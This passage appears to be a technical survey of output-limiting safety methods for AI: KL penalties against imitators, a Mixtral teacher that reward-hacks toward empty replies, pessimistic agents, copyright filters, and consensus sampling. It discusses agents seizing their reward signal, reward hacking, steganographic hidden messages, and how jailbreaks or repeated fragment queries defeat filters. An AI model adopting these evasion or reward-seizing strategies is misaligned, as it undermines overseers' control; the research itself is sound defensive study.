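The theorem shows that an agent can reach a high reward while incurring only a small penalty, which is dangerous only if a very high reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue for this separately. They consider an agent in the real world that could take control of its own reward signal and stop people from interfering. They assume that only such strategies keep the reward near its maximum permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. A reader who rejects these assumptions can accept the theorem without concluding that the agent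 is dangerous.

### Why more data barely help

The amount of training data affects the bound mainly through K(E). As the data grows, the simple events have already happened, and the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest new event in their second month.

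The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows over time, but provably more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T". Some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple new event ahead.

That event may lie too far in the future to matter, since no agent will run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The practical claim therefore rests on experience. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets. Language models have a similar problem with new dates, new products and new kinds of documents, all of which take few words to describe.

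### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time but is now several generations old. The base model, trained only to predict text, wrote a student's lines in a dialogue. A second policy wrote the teacher's lines, with the same base model as its reference p. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

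The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work well. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers instead built a network that takes a total KL budget for the episode as an input and keeps the policy within it. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

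The teachers drifted towards empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for many more rewards. The teachers used much of their budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern of empty replies, and continuing it then used very little. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. 10 nats wasn't enough for that, and the teacher gave empty replies less reliably.

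GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher over the second, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the teacher's divergence from real human conversations exceeds 10 nats, although its divergence from the imitation does not. They are guessing about the training data, and the calculation is exact only for a teacher that always falls silent. A teacher that fell silent half the time could diverge from the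 human data by as little as 4.3 nats.

They then trained the teachers further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the budget per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. This supports their advice to think in terms of total divergence, but other researchers still set budgets per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses about 0.3 nats per token as its main budget because the helpfulness of its models dropped consistently around that level. Over 256 tokens, that is 77 nats, almost four times the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment.

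The experiment supports the claim that the penalty for simple, unusual behaviour can be small when the reference model is a real imitator. But the dialogue contained no unprecedented event, and silence was a quirk of this reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show that high-reward policies are simple in general. Repetition could also explain the small penalty, because language models readily continue a pattern that already fills their context, and this wouldn't require any reasoning about what a human teacher might do.

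Cohen and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence in July 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer model. Some later evidence is more favourable to KL penalties. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), training without the penalty led to reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) in 41.8% to 54.7% of cases. Even a very small penalty cut this to 0.7% or less, though some hacking remained on one prompt, and larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy. The two results are compatible because a penalty can suppress an exploit that is improbable under the reference model but fail to suppress a probable one.

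### Real networks are not Solomonoff inductors

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative result is that no language model works this way. A trained network doesn't contain a twin of every possible program, and nobody can calculate Δ for it, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. They reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If the KL constraint fails for such a reasoner, developers should worry about systems that reason more and more carefully.

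They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent research on such a preference in large networks. This makes the comparison reasonable, but a general preference for simplicity doesn't imply that a network reserves probability for a specific policy after a specific event.

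The objection holds against the exact bound, which no one can use to calculate a safe limit for a real model. It weakens the underlying warning less, because researchers can measure how improbable a given behaviour is under a real reference model. The results vary widely. The strange high-reward text that Kwa and colleagues found by automated search had a surprisal of 1,340 nats, while the Mixtral teacher could fall silent with less than 20. A reader on the forum LessWrong compared Cohen and colleagues' result to adversarial images, in which a tiny, optimised change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. That comparison suggests that an optimiser can exploit an imperfect model even if the model is not an ideal reasoner.

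### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair replaces the average over candidate models with the minimum. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines an imitator that ranks the candidates by weight and keeps as plausible each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

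Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predict how a pharmacist would respond to a request for a dangerous dose:

| Response | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| Ask why | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.25 |
| Agree | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | | 0.15 |

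Averaging the models' probabilities gives agreement a 1.5% chance, which the optimiser can amplify. Taking the minimum instead makes agreement impossible, because two plausible models assign it zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL budget measured against this imitator also holds for the demonstrators themselves. Call the imitator p_min, and suppose that the true distribution h is one of the plausible models. The minimum over a set that includes h can't exceed h, so for every sequence of actions y,

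p_min(y) ≤ h(y), and therefore ln(q(y)/p_min(y)) ≥ ln(q(y)/h(y)).

Averaging both sides of the second inequality under q gives

KL(q ‖ p_min) ≥ KL(q ‖ h).

If the left side is at most K, the right side is too. Anything the demonstrators would never do has zero probability under p_min, so the budget rules it out. This solves the problem of the imitation differing from the demonstrators, but a KL budget still only weakly limits things the demonstrators would do very rarely.

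### What the repair costs

The proof holds only if the true model stays in the plausible set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it admits more models, so they disagree more and the system asks for help more often. In the pharmacist example, α = 0.2 would exclude model C. If C were the truth, the minimum for "Ask why" would rise to 0.30, above the true 0.25, and the proof would fail.

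In an example of the method, an imitator learns from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the agent's choices, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

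The general guarantees are much weaker than this performance. Let θ be the probability of asking for help at a given step. For a set of |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

For the travel agent, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Because the sum of the cubes is finite, requests become rarer over time, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum would be finite, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

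Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of any event that is unlikely under the demonstrator, without anyone having to define which events are bad. As the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, the bound for the imitator does too, but only logarithmically. With the travel agent's settings, the bound is vacuous even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), so in practice it is useful only for events that the demonstrator would never cause.

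If the served policy has to act without asking for help, the probability reserved for asking counts against its KL budget. When the plausible models' minimum probabilities for each action add up to 0.85, any policy that always chooses an action itself has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.85), or 0.16 nats. Over 100 such steps, that comes to 16 nats, so a policy with a budget of 10 must sometimes abstain. Cohen and colleagues would let it abstain and have a human take over. If no action has a positive probability under every plausible model, the policy can't act at all.

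The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. No leading language model is trained this way. A small ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The true model must also be among the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic for human behaviour. They hope a close approximation would be enough but haven't proved it.

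A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another wrote that rewards may generalise to new situations better than behaviour does. A person can reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are unlike anything that person would have done. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect the method to allow somewhat superhuman performance but not the best possible, because a constraint that prevents inhuman behaviour also rules out some inhuman solutions.

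### Golden Handcuffs

A different line of work applies pessimism to an agent's beliefs about the world, so it needs no imitation of humans. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers enough of the most probable world models to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs. It chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models and sometimes defers to a trusted mentor. With enough pessimism, the agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause any event from a chosen class, even if its designers never specified the event.

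Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar result with a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs include the possibility of a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from novelty and much to lose. Whenever its expected future value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from better strategies.

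The safety proof turns the little-constraint theorem around. The agent's prior includes worlds in which a new event E leads to a reward of −L forever, and no past data can rule them out. If these worlds have a combined probability P after E happens, the expected value is at most

(1 − P) × 1 + P × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × P.

This is −1 or less whenever P is at least 2/(L + 1). A simple event has a short description, so P can't be too small. For some constant C, if

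L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimising part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so. The uncertainty that an optimiser could exploit in the imitator now deters the agent from acting.

The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of times it does noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the constants can be enormous. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L must be at least 10³⁰. The proven upper bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it would exceed 10³² steps. The true number might be much lower, but no experiments have tested this.

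Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. The agent is uncomputable, like the ideal imitator, so the objection about real networks applies to this guarantee too. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities. The mentors must themselves be safe, including in situations the agent has created. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who later takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

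## Filtering by likelihood ratio to a model known to be safe

A developer who doesn't trust a learned imitation can use a safe model, trained without the forbidden material, as the reference. A stronger model writes the answers, and a filter rejects any answer to which the stronger model assigns a far higher probability than the safe model does. Researchers first developed this method for copyright, where it is fairly clear what to leave out of the safe model's training data.

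### Near access-freeness and CP-k

In the United States, someone who sues for copyright infringement has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues built a definition on the idea of access. Let p_C be a model trained without the protected work C. A served distribution q is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, protected work C and output y,

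q(y | x) ≤ 2^k × p_C(y | x).

This is the ratio-cap inequality with M = 2^k, where k is a number of bits. Each work can have its own reference model.

Training one model per protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. Whichever work C is, one of the two models has never seen it. Their CP-k rule then filters the output of a strong model s, which may have learned from all the data:

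1. Draw an answer y from s.
2. Accept it if log₂(s(y | x) / p(y | x)) is at most k for both half-data models p.
3. Otherwise draw again, and continue until an answer passes.

Let ν be the probability that a draw passes. Because the rule continues until an answer passes, it serves each acceptable answer with probability s(y | x)/ν, which gives

q(y | x) ≤ (2^k / ν) × p(y | x).

A lower k reduces 2^k but also lowers ν. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k to the median log-ratio. Half the draws then pass, and the cap is only one bit above k.

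One test of the rule used an image generator trained on a standard set of small photographs plus many copies of two pictures. The generator often reproduced those two pictures. The log-ratios of its images fell into two separate groups, and the group with high ratios contained exactly the copies. A threshold of 500 bits removed 3.5% of the output, and none of 2,000 images that passed the filter was a copy.

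Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce any given picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even with a cap as high as about 2⁵⁰¹, the probability of an exact copy is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. That figure covers only a copy that matches in every pixel. A slightly altered copy could infringe too, and the altered copies together are far more probable than the exact one.

Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that nobody can check k directly for an arbitrary model, because that would require comparing the two models on every possible output. For CP-k, estimating ν by running the rule many times is enough. They also object that a defendant could claim a smaller k by picking a different safe model for each prompt.

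### When almost nothing passes

The acceptance rate ν depends on the prompt, which an attacker chooses. Suppose k is 10 bits and, under a jailbreak, only one in a million of the strong model's answers passes the test, and every answer that passes is harmful. CP-k keeps sampling until an answer passes, so it always serves a harmful one. The inequality still holds, but the cap for this prompt has grown from about 1,000 to about a billion.

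Aloni Cohen (2026) proves an extreme version of this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. (He is not the Cohen behind the results on imitation.) He constructs a training algorithm that stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a prompt contains the description, the model returns the stored work with probability 1.

He applies this to a companion of CP-k, which gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under the two half-data models. The model with the work in its table gives every other output zero probability, so only the work is left, and rescaling raises its probability to 1, however small its probability under the other model. With CP-k, the same construction can make the program run forever. No real model works this way, but the example shows that a cap that varies with the prompt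 gives no protection on prompts where the cap is large.

### VALID, a filter that can abstain

VALID, the method that Emde and colleagues use to obtain their domain certificates, avoids both problems by limiting the number of attempts and hiding the prompt from the safe model. The safe model, called the guide, is a small language model trained from scratch on text from the permitted domain. For an answer y of L tokens, VALID works as follows:

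1. The strong model s writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The guide p computes the likelihood of y on its own, without the prompt.
3. If log₂(s(y | x) / p(y)) is at most k × L, the user receives y.
4. Otherwise the program tries again, and after T failed attempts it abstains.

The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the log-ratio does. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the strong model assigns every token a probability of 0.1. The guide assigns 0.05 to each token of a permitted answer and 0.01 to each token of a forbidden one. The log-ratio is 1 bit per token for the permitted answer and 3.3 bits per token for the forbidden one. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would accept a forbidden answer of 5 tokens and reject a permitted answer of 30. A threshold of 2 bits per token separates the two at every length.

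The theorem states that for every answer y and every prompt x,

q(y | x) ≤ 2^(kL) × T × p(y).

The bound holds because an answer y reaches the user only if it passes the test, which requires s(y | x) ≤ 2^(kL) × p(y). Each draw therefore produces y with at most that probability, and T draws raise the chance by a factor of at most T. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so a jailbreak can change what the strong model writes without changing the guide's likelihood for a given text. The factor T replaces 1/ν in the CP-k bound because the program stops after T attempts.

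Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Permitted domain | Strong model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other prose |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | News on other subjects, and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on other subjects |

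They first set k in each domain so that the filter rejected 10% of the permitted texts. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden texts then had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical domain, the median certificate was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability the strong model gave the same text on an ordinary prompt. The filter best separated medical from other texts at k = 5.35, rejecting 99% of the forbidden texts and 1% of the permitted ones.

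Stricter certificates leave fewer useful answers. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the strong model alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when every forbidden test text needed a certificate of 10⁻⁵ or lower, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. The service in the paper's example needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹.

Hiding the prompt from the guide also means that VALID can accept a reply that doesn't fit the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that is asked how often to shower and replies "Once a year." The guide accepts the reply because it would be a good answer about tax returns. They also warn that a small guide often can't tell a sentence from its opposite. VALID can therefore prevent a medical chatbot from discussing explosives, but it is unlikely to prevent it from recommending a fatal dose in ordinary medical language.

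### From one string to all forbidden strings

The theorem bounds the probability of one exact string. To bound the chance of any forbidden answer, add up the certificates. For forbidden strings of 50 tokens, with T = 1 and a threshold of 1 bit per token, this gives

q(U) ≤ 2⁵⁰ × p(U).

The factor 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, so the bound is vacuous unless the guide gives the whole set of forbidden strings a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵. Meeting the earlier target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would require that probability to be below about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. At k = 5.35, the factor is about 10⁸⁰.

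Whether a guide can meet such requirements depends on how many ways there are to phrase the forbidden content. Suppose the guide gives each forbidden token a probability of 0.01, as before, and a writer has four equally good choices at each of the 50 positions, which allows about 10³⁰ versions of the text. At k = 5.35, each version has a certificate of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the certificates add up to about 40 billion, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. At k = 1, they add up to about 10⁻⁵⁵. The sum is useful only if the threshold k plus the bits of choice in phrasing (here 2 per token) is less than the guide's surprisal (here 6.6 bits per token).

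Averaging the log-ratio over the whole answer also lets permitted text offset forbidden text. With a threshold of 2 bits per token, a permitted token that uses only 1 bit leaves 1 bit to spare. A forbidden passage of 50 tokens at 3.3 bits each therefore passes if the same answer contains 67 tokens of ordinary permitted text. An attacker could get this text by asking for some health advice first. The certificate for any one such answer is only about 10⁻¹¹⁷, because it includes the exact wording of the advice. But the attacker doesn't care which advice comes first, and the certificates for all the possible openings add up to far more than 1.

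### Anchored decoding

Rejecting a whole answer wastes the computation that went into it. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, correct the strong model at every token instead. Their safe model, or anchor, has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method looks for the next-token distribution closest to the strong model s whose KL divergence from the anchor p stays within an allowance. The solution is a geometric mixture,

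q(i) ∝ p(i)^(1−θ) × s(i)^θ,

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is as large as the allowance permits. At θ = 0 the program samples from the anchor, and at θ = 1 from the strong model.

Suppose the strong model has memorised a novel and gives the next word a probability of 0.99, while the anchor gives it 0.01. Following the strong model completely diverges from the anchor by 4.5 nats. An allowance of 0.5 nats lets the word's probability rise to 0.22, and 3 nats lets it rise to 0.77.

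Each step adds k nats to the allowance, and unused nats carry over, so the program can use fewer on words where the two models agree and more on later words. If the prompt looks memorised, the program starts with a debt equal to the average of the five largest log-ratios between the two models over the prompt's tokens. The debt is included because He and colleagues found that copying usually begins early in an answer.

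The divergence of the whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, so it is at most K = k × T_max, where k is the limit per step and T_max is the maximum number of tokens. With k = 3 nats and T_max = 200, K is 600 nats.

He and colleagues measured copying on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, and factual accuracy on biographies. The table shows the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the anchor, TinyComma 1.8B:

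| Method | Supported claims in biographies | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| Blocking word sequences from a list (MemFree) | 37% | 3.2 |
| Taking common words from the small model (TokenSwap) | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Anchored decoding ran only about 1.1 times slower than the strong model alone, and the pattern was similar for five other pairs of models. It works well as a practical way to reduce copying. He et al. suggest using it for safety too, with an anchor chosen to match the policy a company wants to enforce.

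### When a budget certifies nothing

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these measurements. In an unreviewed preprint from May 2026, since revised, Vijayavallabh derives a simple condition for when a budget proves nothing. Let U be any event, such as an answer that contains a particular passage. Take the distribution that serves only outputs in U, in proportion to their probability under the anchor. Each of these outputs has

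q(y) = p(y) / p(U), so ln(q(y)/p(y)) = −ln p(U).

The log-ratio is the same for every output, so its average and its maximum both equal the surprisal of U. A KL budget or ratio cap of at least that size therefore permits a model that produces only U. Below that size, the ratio cap is again much stricter than the KL budget.

Vijayavallabh then compared published budgets with the surprisal of 758 protected passages from novels. A 50-token stretch had a median surprisal of 159.8 nats under the anchor, even given the true text before it. For answers of up to 200 tokens, the budgets limit the probability of such a stretch as follows:

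| Method | Budget for the whole answer | Highest probability permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored decoding, k = 0.5 | 100 nats | 63% |
| Anchored decoding, k = 3 | 600 nats | 100% |
| Best-of-64 from the anchor | 4.16 nats | 10⁻⁶⁷·⁶ |

According to Vijayavallabh, He et al. use k = 3. At that setting, the budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages. But the program releases its budget gradually, and only 150 nats are available by the 50th token. For a stretch of text at the start of an answer, this lowers the limit from 100% to about 94%, which is hardly more useful.

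None of more than 100,000 test runs exceeded its budget, so the accounting is correct. The threshold also predicted real behaviour quite well. Across nine pairs of models, copying began when k reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the anchor's surprisal per token, so the method allowed copying only at settings where its certificate was already void.

Allocating the divergence budget better can't fix this. On ordinary text, the strong model diverges from the anchor by about 0.86 nats per token, or 171 nats over 200 tokens. A budget large enough for one ordinary answer from the strong model is therefore large enough to permit the median protected stretch. With a much smaller budget, the output stays close to the anchor almost everywhere. For example, a total budget of 4.16 nats allows at most five tokens, on average, to diverge by 0.86 nats each.

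### Choosing whole drafts instead

Best-of-n sampling from the anchor caps the likelihood ratio at n, so the budget for the whole answer is only ln n nats. Vijayavallabh compared it with anchored decoding on 500 ordinary prompts. A language model judged each answer against one from the strong model, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie.

At k = 0.5, the only published setting that limits a 50-token stretch, anchored decoding scored no better than the anchor alone (a difference of −0.003). Best-of-64 scored 0.10 higher than a single draft from the anchor. The judge was unreliable and gave the same verdict in both answer orders on only about a third of the items, but a larger judge found a gap in the same direction. No human rated the answers. Best-of-64 also used a separate scoring model, which anchored decoding did not.

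The ranking reverses in several settings where anchored decoding's budget is vacuous and the program serves the strong model almost unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter strong model in its normal chat format, anchored decoding beat best-of-64 by 0.14. On trivia questions, anchored decoding at k = 20 got 61.8% right and selection got 19.0%, because selection fails when none of the anchor's drafts is correct. Selection also takes more computation: on a server that runs only the anchor, 64 drafts take about 22 times as much as one answer from anchored decoding. With equal computation, selection lost by 0.03.

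Vijayavallabh tested for leaks with a scorer that preferred the outputs to which a memorising model assigned the highest probability. With a clean anchor, this produced no near-verbatim copies of any of the 100 passages tested, which puts the copying rate below 3% per passage with 95% confidence. He then deliberately contaminated several anchors. Selecting from n = 64 samples made copying up to seven times as frequent as in the contaminated anchors alone, well below the theoretical limit of 64 times.

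He concludes that no configuration he ran combined a checkable guarantee with good answers, a practical number of queries and acceptable cost. For copyright, a simple blocklist worked better on the works it listed. It cut a memorising model's copying from 42% to 2% of the words without harming ordinary answers, but it does not protect unlisted works.

### Harmful content has a much lower surprisal

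Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas. Dangerous instructions usually do harm through their ideas, however they are worded. The relevant surprisal is therefore that of the whole set U, which can be far lower than that of any single text in it.

The second row of the table assumes four equally likely choices at each of the 50 positions in the passage. The last three rows are for anchors that give a harmful answer to some prompt with the stated probability.

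| Event | Surprisal under the anchor | Permitted by a KL budget of 100 nats | Permitted by best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact 50-token passage | 159.8 nats | 63% | 10⁻⁶⁷·⁶ |
| The passage in any of 10³⁰ phrasings | 90.5 nats | 100% | 10⁻³⁷·⁵ |
| Harmful answer, once in a billion | 20.7 nats | 100% | 0.000006% |
| Harmful answer, once in a million | 13.8 nats | 100% | 0.006% |
| Harmful answer, once in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 100% | 0.6% |

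With a budget of k = 0.5 nats per token, anchored decoding is already no better than its anchor, and the KL bound still guarantees nothing about harmful answers in any of these cases. Even for the anchor with a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, k would have to be below 0.1 before the bound excluded anything for a 200-token answer, and the bound would still be far too weak for safety.

A safe model is also harder to find for harm than for copyright. Leaving out one document about a poison protects much less than leaving out one novel, because the same facts appear in many other documents, and a capable model may work out the rest from ordinary chemistry. Splitting the data into halves doesn't help when both halves contain the facts. VALID's guide is a better candidate because its training data leaves out whole subjects, but such a guide suits only products with a narrow purpose.

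### What happens over many queries

If each response has a ratio cap of M relative to the same safe model, whatever the prompt, then a conversation with m responses has a cap of M^m. This holds even if the user adapts every question to the previous answers. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the responses and the user's messages, each given the conversation so far. The user's messages have the same probabilities whichever model answers, so they cancel out of the ratio. In nats, the budgets for the responses add up to m × ln M.

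For best-of-64, Vijayavallabh calculates that 38 responses keep the total below the 159.8 nats of the median protected stretch. With more responses, the certificate no longer rules out that the conversation as a whole reveals the stretch. The chance that at least one response contains the entire stretch grows much more slowly. After m queries it is at most m × 64 × p(U), which is still below 10⁻⁶⁰ for 10,000 queries.

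The difference matters only if the text can leak in pieces. A scorer that colludes with the user could leak it this way by always choosing the draft that encodes the next piece. Vijayavallabh proposes two remedies. One is to allow a total of 38 queries to everyone who might pool their answers, which in practice means the whole service. The other is to use a trusted scorer, one that has never seen the work and ignores the user's instructions. He admits that few public services would accept the cap. The trusted scorer he tested raised quality by only 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the untrusted one.

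The limit would come sooner for harmful content. If the anchor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of revealing a dangerous procedure over a whole conversation, the surprisal is 27.6 nats, and the certificate for best-of-64 covers only six responses.

VALID has a similar weakness, because its certificates are strong only for long strings. In the earlier example with k = 5.35, the certificate was 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for a forbidden text of 50 tokens, but it is 17% for a two-token fragment. If the strong model produced each fragment as often as the bound allows, a user who requested the text two tokens at a time and repeated each request until it worked would need about 150 requests on average.

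Cohen proves that for any k above zero, a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user recover the entire training set. The safe model in his proof outputs pure noise, so it does not copy the training data.

For instance, suppose the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip. With k = 0.1 bits, the served model may give one answer a probability of up to 53.6%. If it favours the correct value of a particular bit in a protected work, a user who asks about that bit 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Repeating this for each bit reveals the work, even though each individual answer is almost indistinguishable from noise. Some evidence suggests that repetition also works against real systems. Cohen describes an attack on image generators, called VA3, that reliably produced copies despite a CP-k filter, though the filter tested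 differed somewhat from the original.

His replacement definition covers the user's whole interaction with the model. It protects people who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it. Differentially private training limits how much any single document can change the trained model. He proves that it provides this protection for any number of queries, as long as no protected work influences more than one training document.

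Even with this method, access to the protected works can multiply the chance of copying by about e^ε × N, where ε is the privacy parameter and N is the number of protected works behind the data. At ε = 5 and N = 200,000, this factor is about 30 million. The method is also poorly suited to safety. Limiting the influence of each document doesn't remove a dangerous fact that appears in hundreds of them. The definition also deliberately excludes users who set out to copy, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold against users who are trying to obtain the harmful output.

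## Accepting only what several models would have said

The filters in the previous section need a reference model that someone has identified as safe. Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, uses a group of k models and assumes only that at least s of them are safe, without anyone having to know which ones. The others may be unreliable or under an attacker's control.

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for harms that inspection can't catch. A misaligned model could plant a security flaw in a program or hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography), and they cite proofs that no inspector, however intelligent, can reliably detect either. The method instead compares how likely different models were to write the same text. If one model writes a text that a second model was about equally likely to write, serving it is hardly riskier than using the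 second model alone. The drawback is that the method rejects a brilliant answer that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that model could also be the malicious one.

### How a round works

1. The program picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
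4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R failed rounds it abstains.

Here are two candidates with k = 3 and s = 2:

| Candidate | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0233 | 86% |
| Second | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0067 | 0.000015% |

Raising the probability that model C gives the second text would not make it a more frequent output. If C doubled that probability, the text would come up about twice as often but be half as likely to be accepted each time.

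With s = 1, only the lowest of the models' probabilities counts, as in the copyright-protection method by Vyas and colleagues and in the imitator that asks for help. One safe model is then enough for safety, but any model can block any answer by giving it zero probability.

### Why the risk stays low

The chance that a round draws y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so a round serves y with probability

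(p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍ₛ₎(y)) / s,

where p₍₁₎(y) is the lowest of the k probabilities, p₍₂₎(y) the second lowest, and so on.

Now take any s of the models. Their probabilities for y add up to at least as much as the s lowest ones, so a round serves y with at most their average probability. Summing over all outputs in an unsafe set U shows that a round serves an unsafe output with at most the average risk of these s models. Over R rounds the chance is at most R times as large:

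q(U) ≤ R × (average of p_i(U) over the safest s models).

The argument holds for every U and every group of s models, so it holds for the safest group even if we don't know which group that is. The result is the ratio-cap inequality with M = R and the average of the safe models as the reference.

If A and B each have a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ and R is 10, the risk is at most 10⁻⁹, even if C's output is always harmful. This meets the earlier target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. But if B is also malicious, the two safest models include a malicious one, so the bound guarantees nothing. If B and C always give the same harmful answer and A never does, the program accepts that answer 75% of the time it comes up.

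### Abstention and overlap

Let Z be the chance that a round serves an answer, which is the sum of the expression above over all y. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker risk bound, though the factor in that bound never exceeds 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often must have a higher worst-case ratio to the safe models' average.

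Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It equals 1 minus their total variation distance, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

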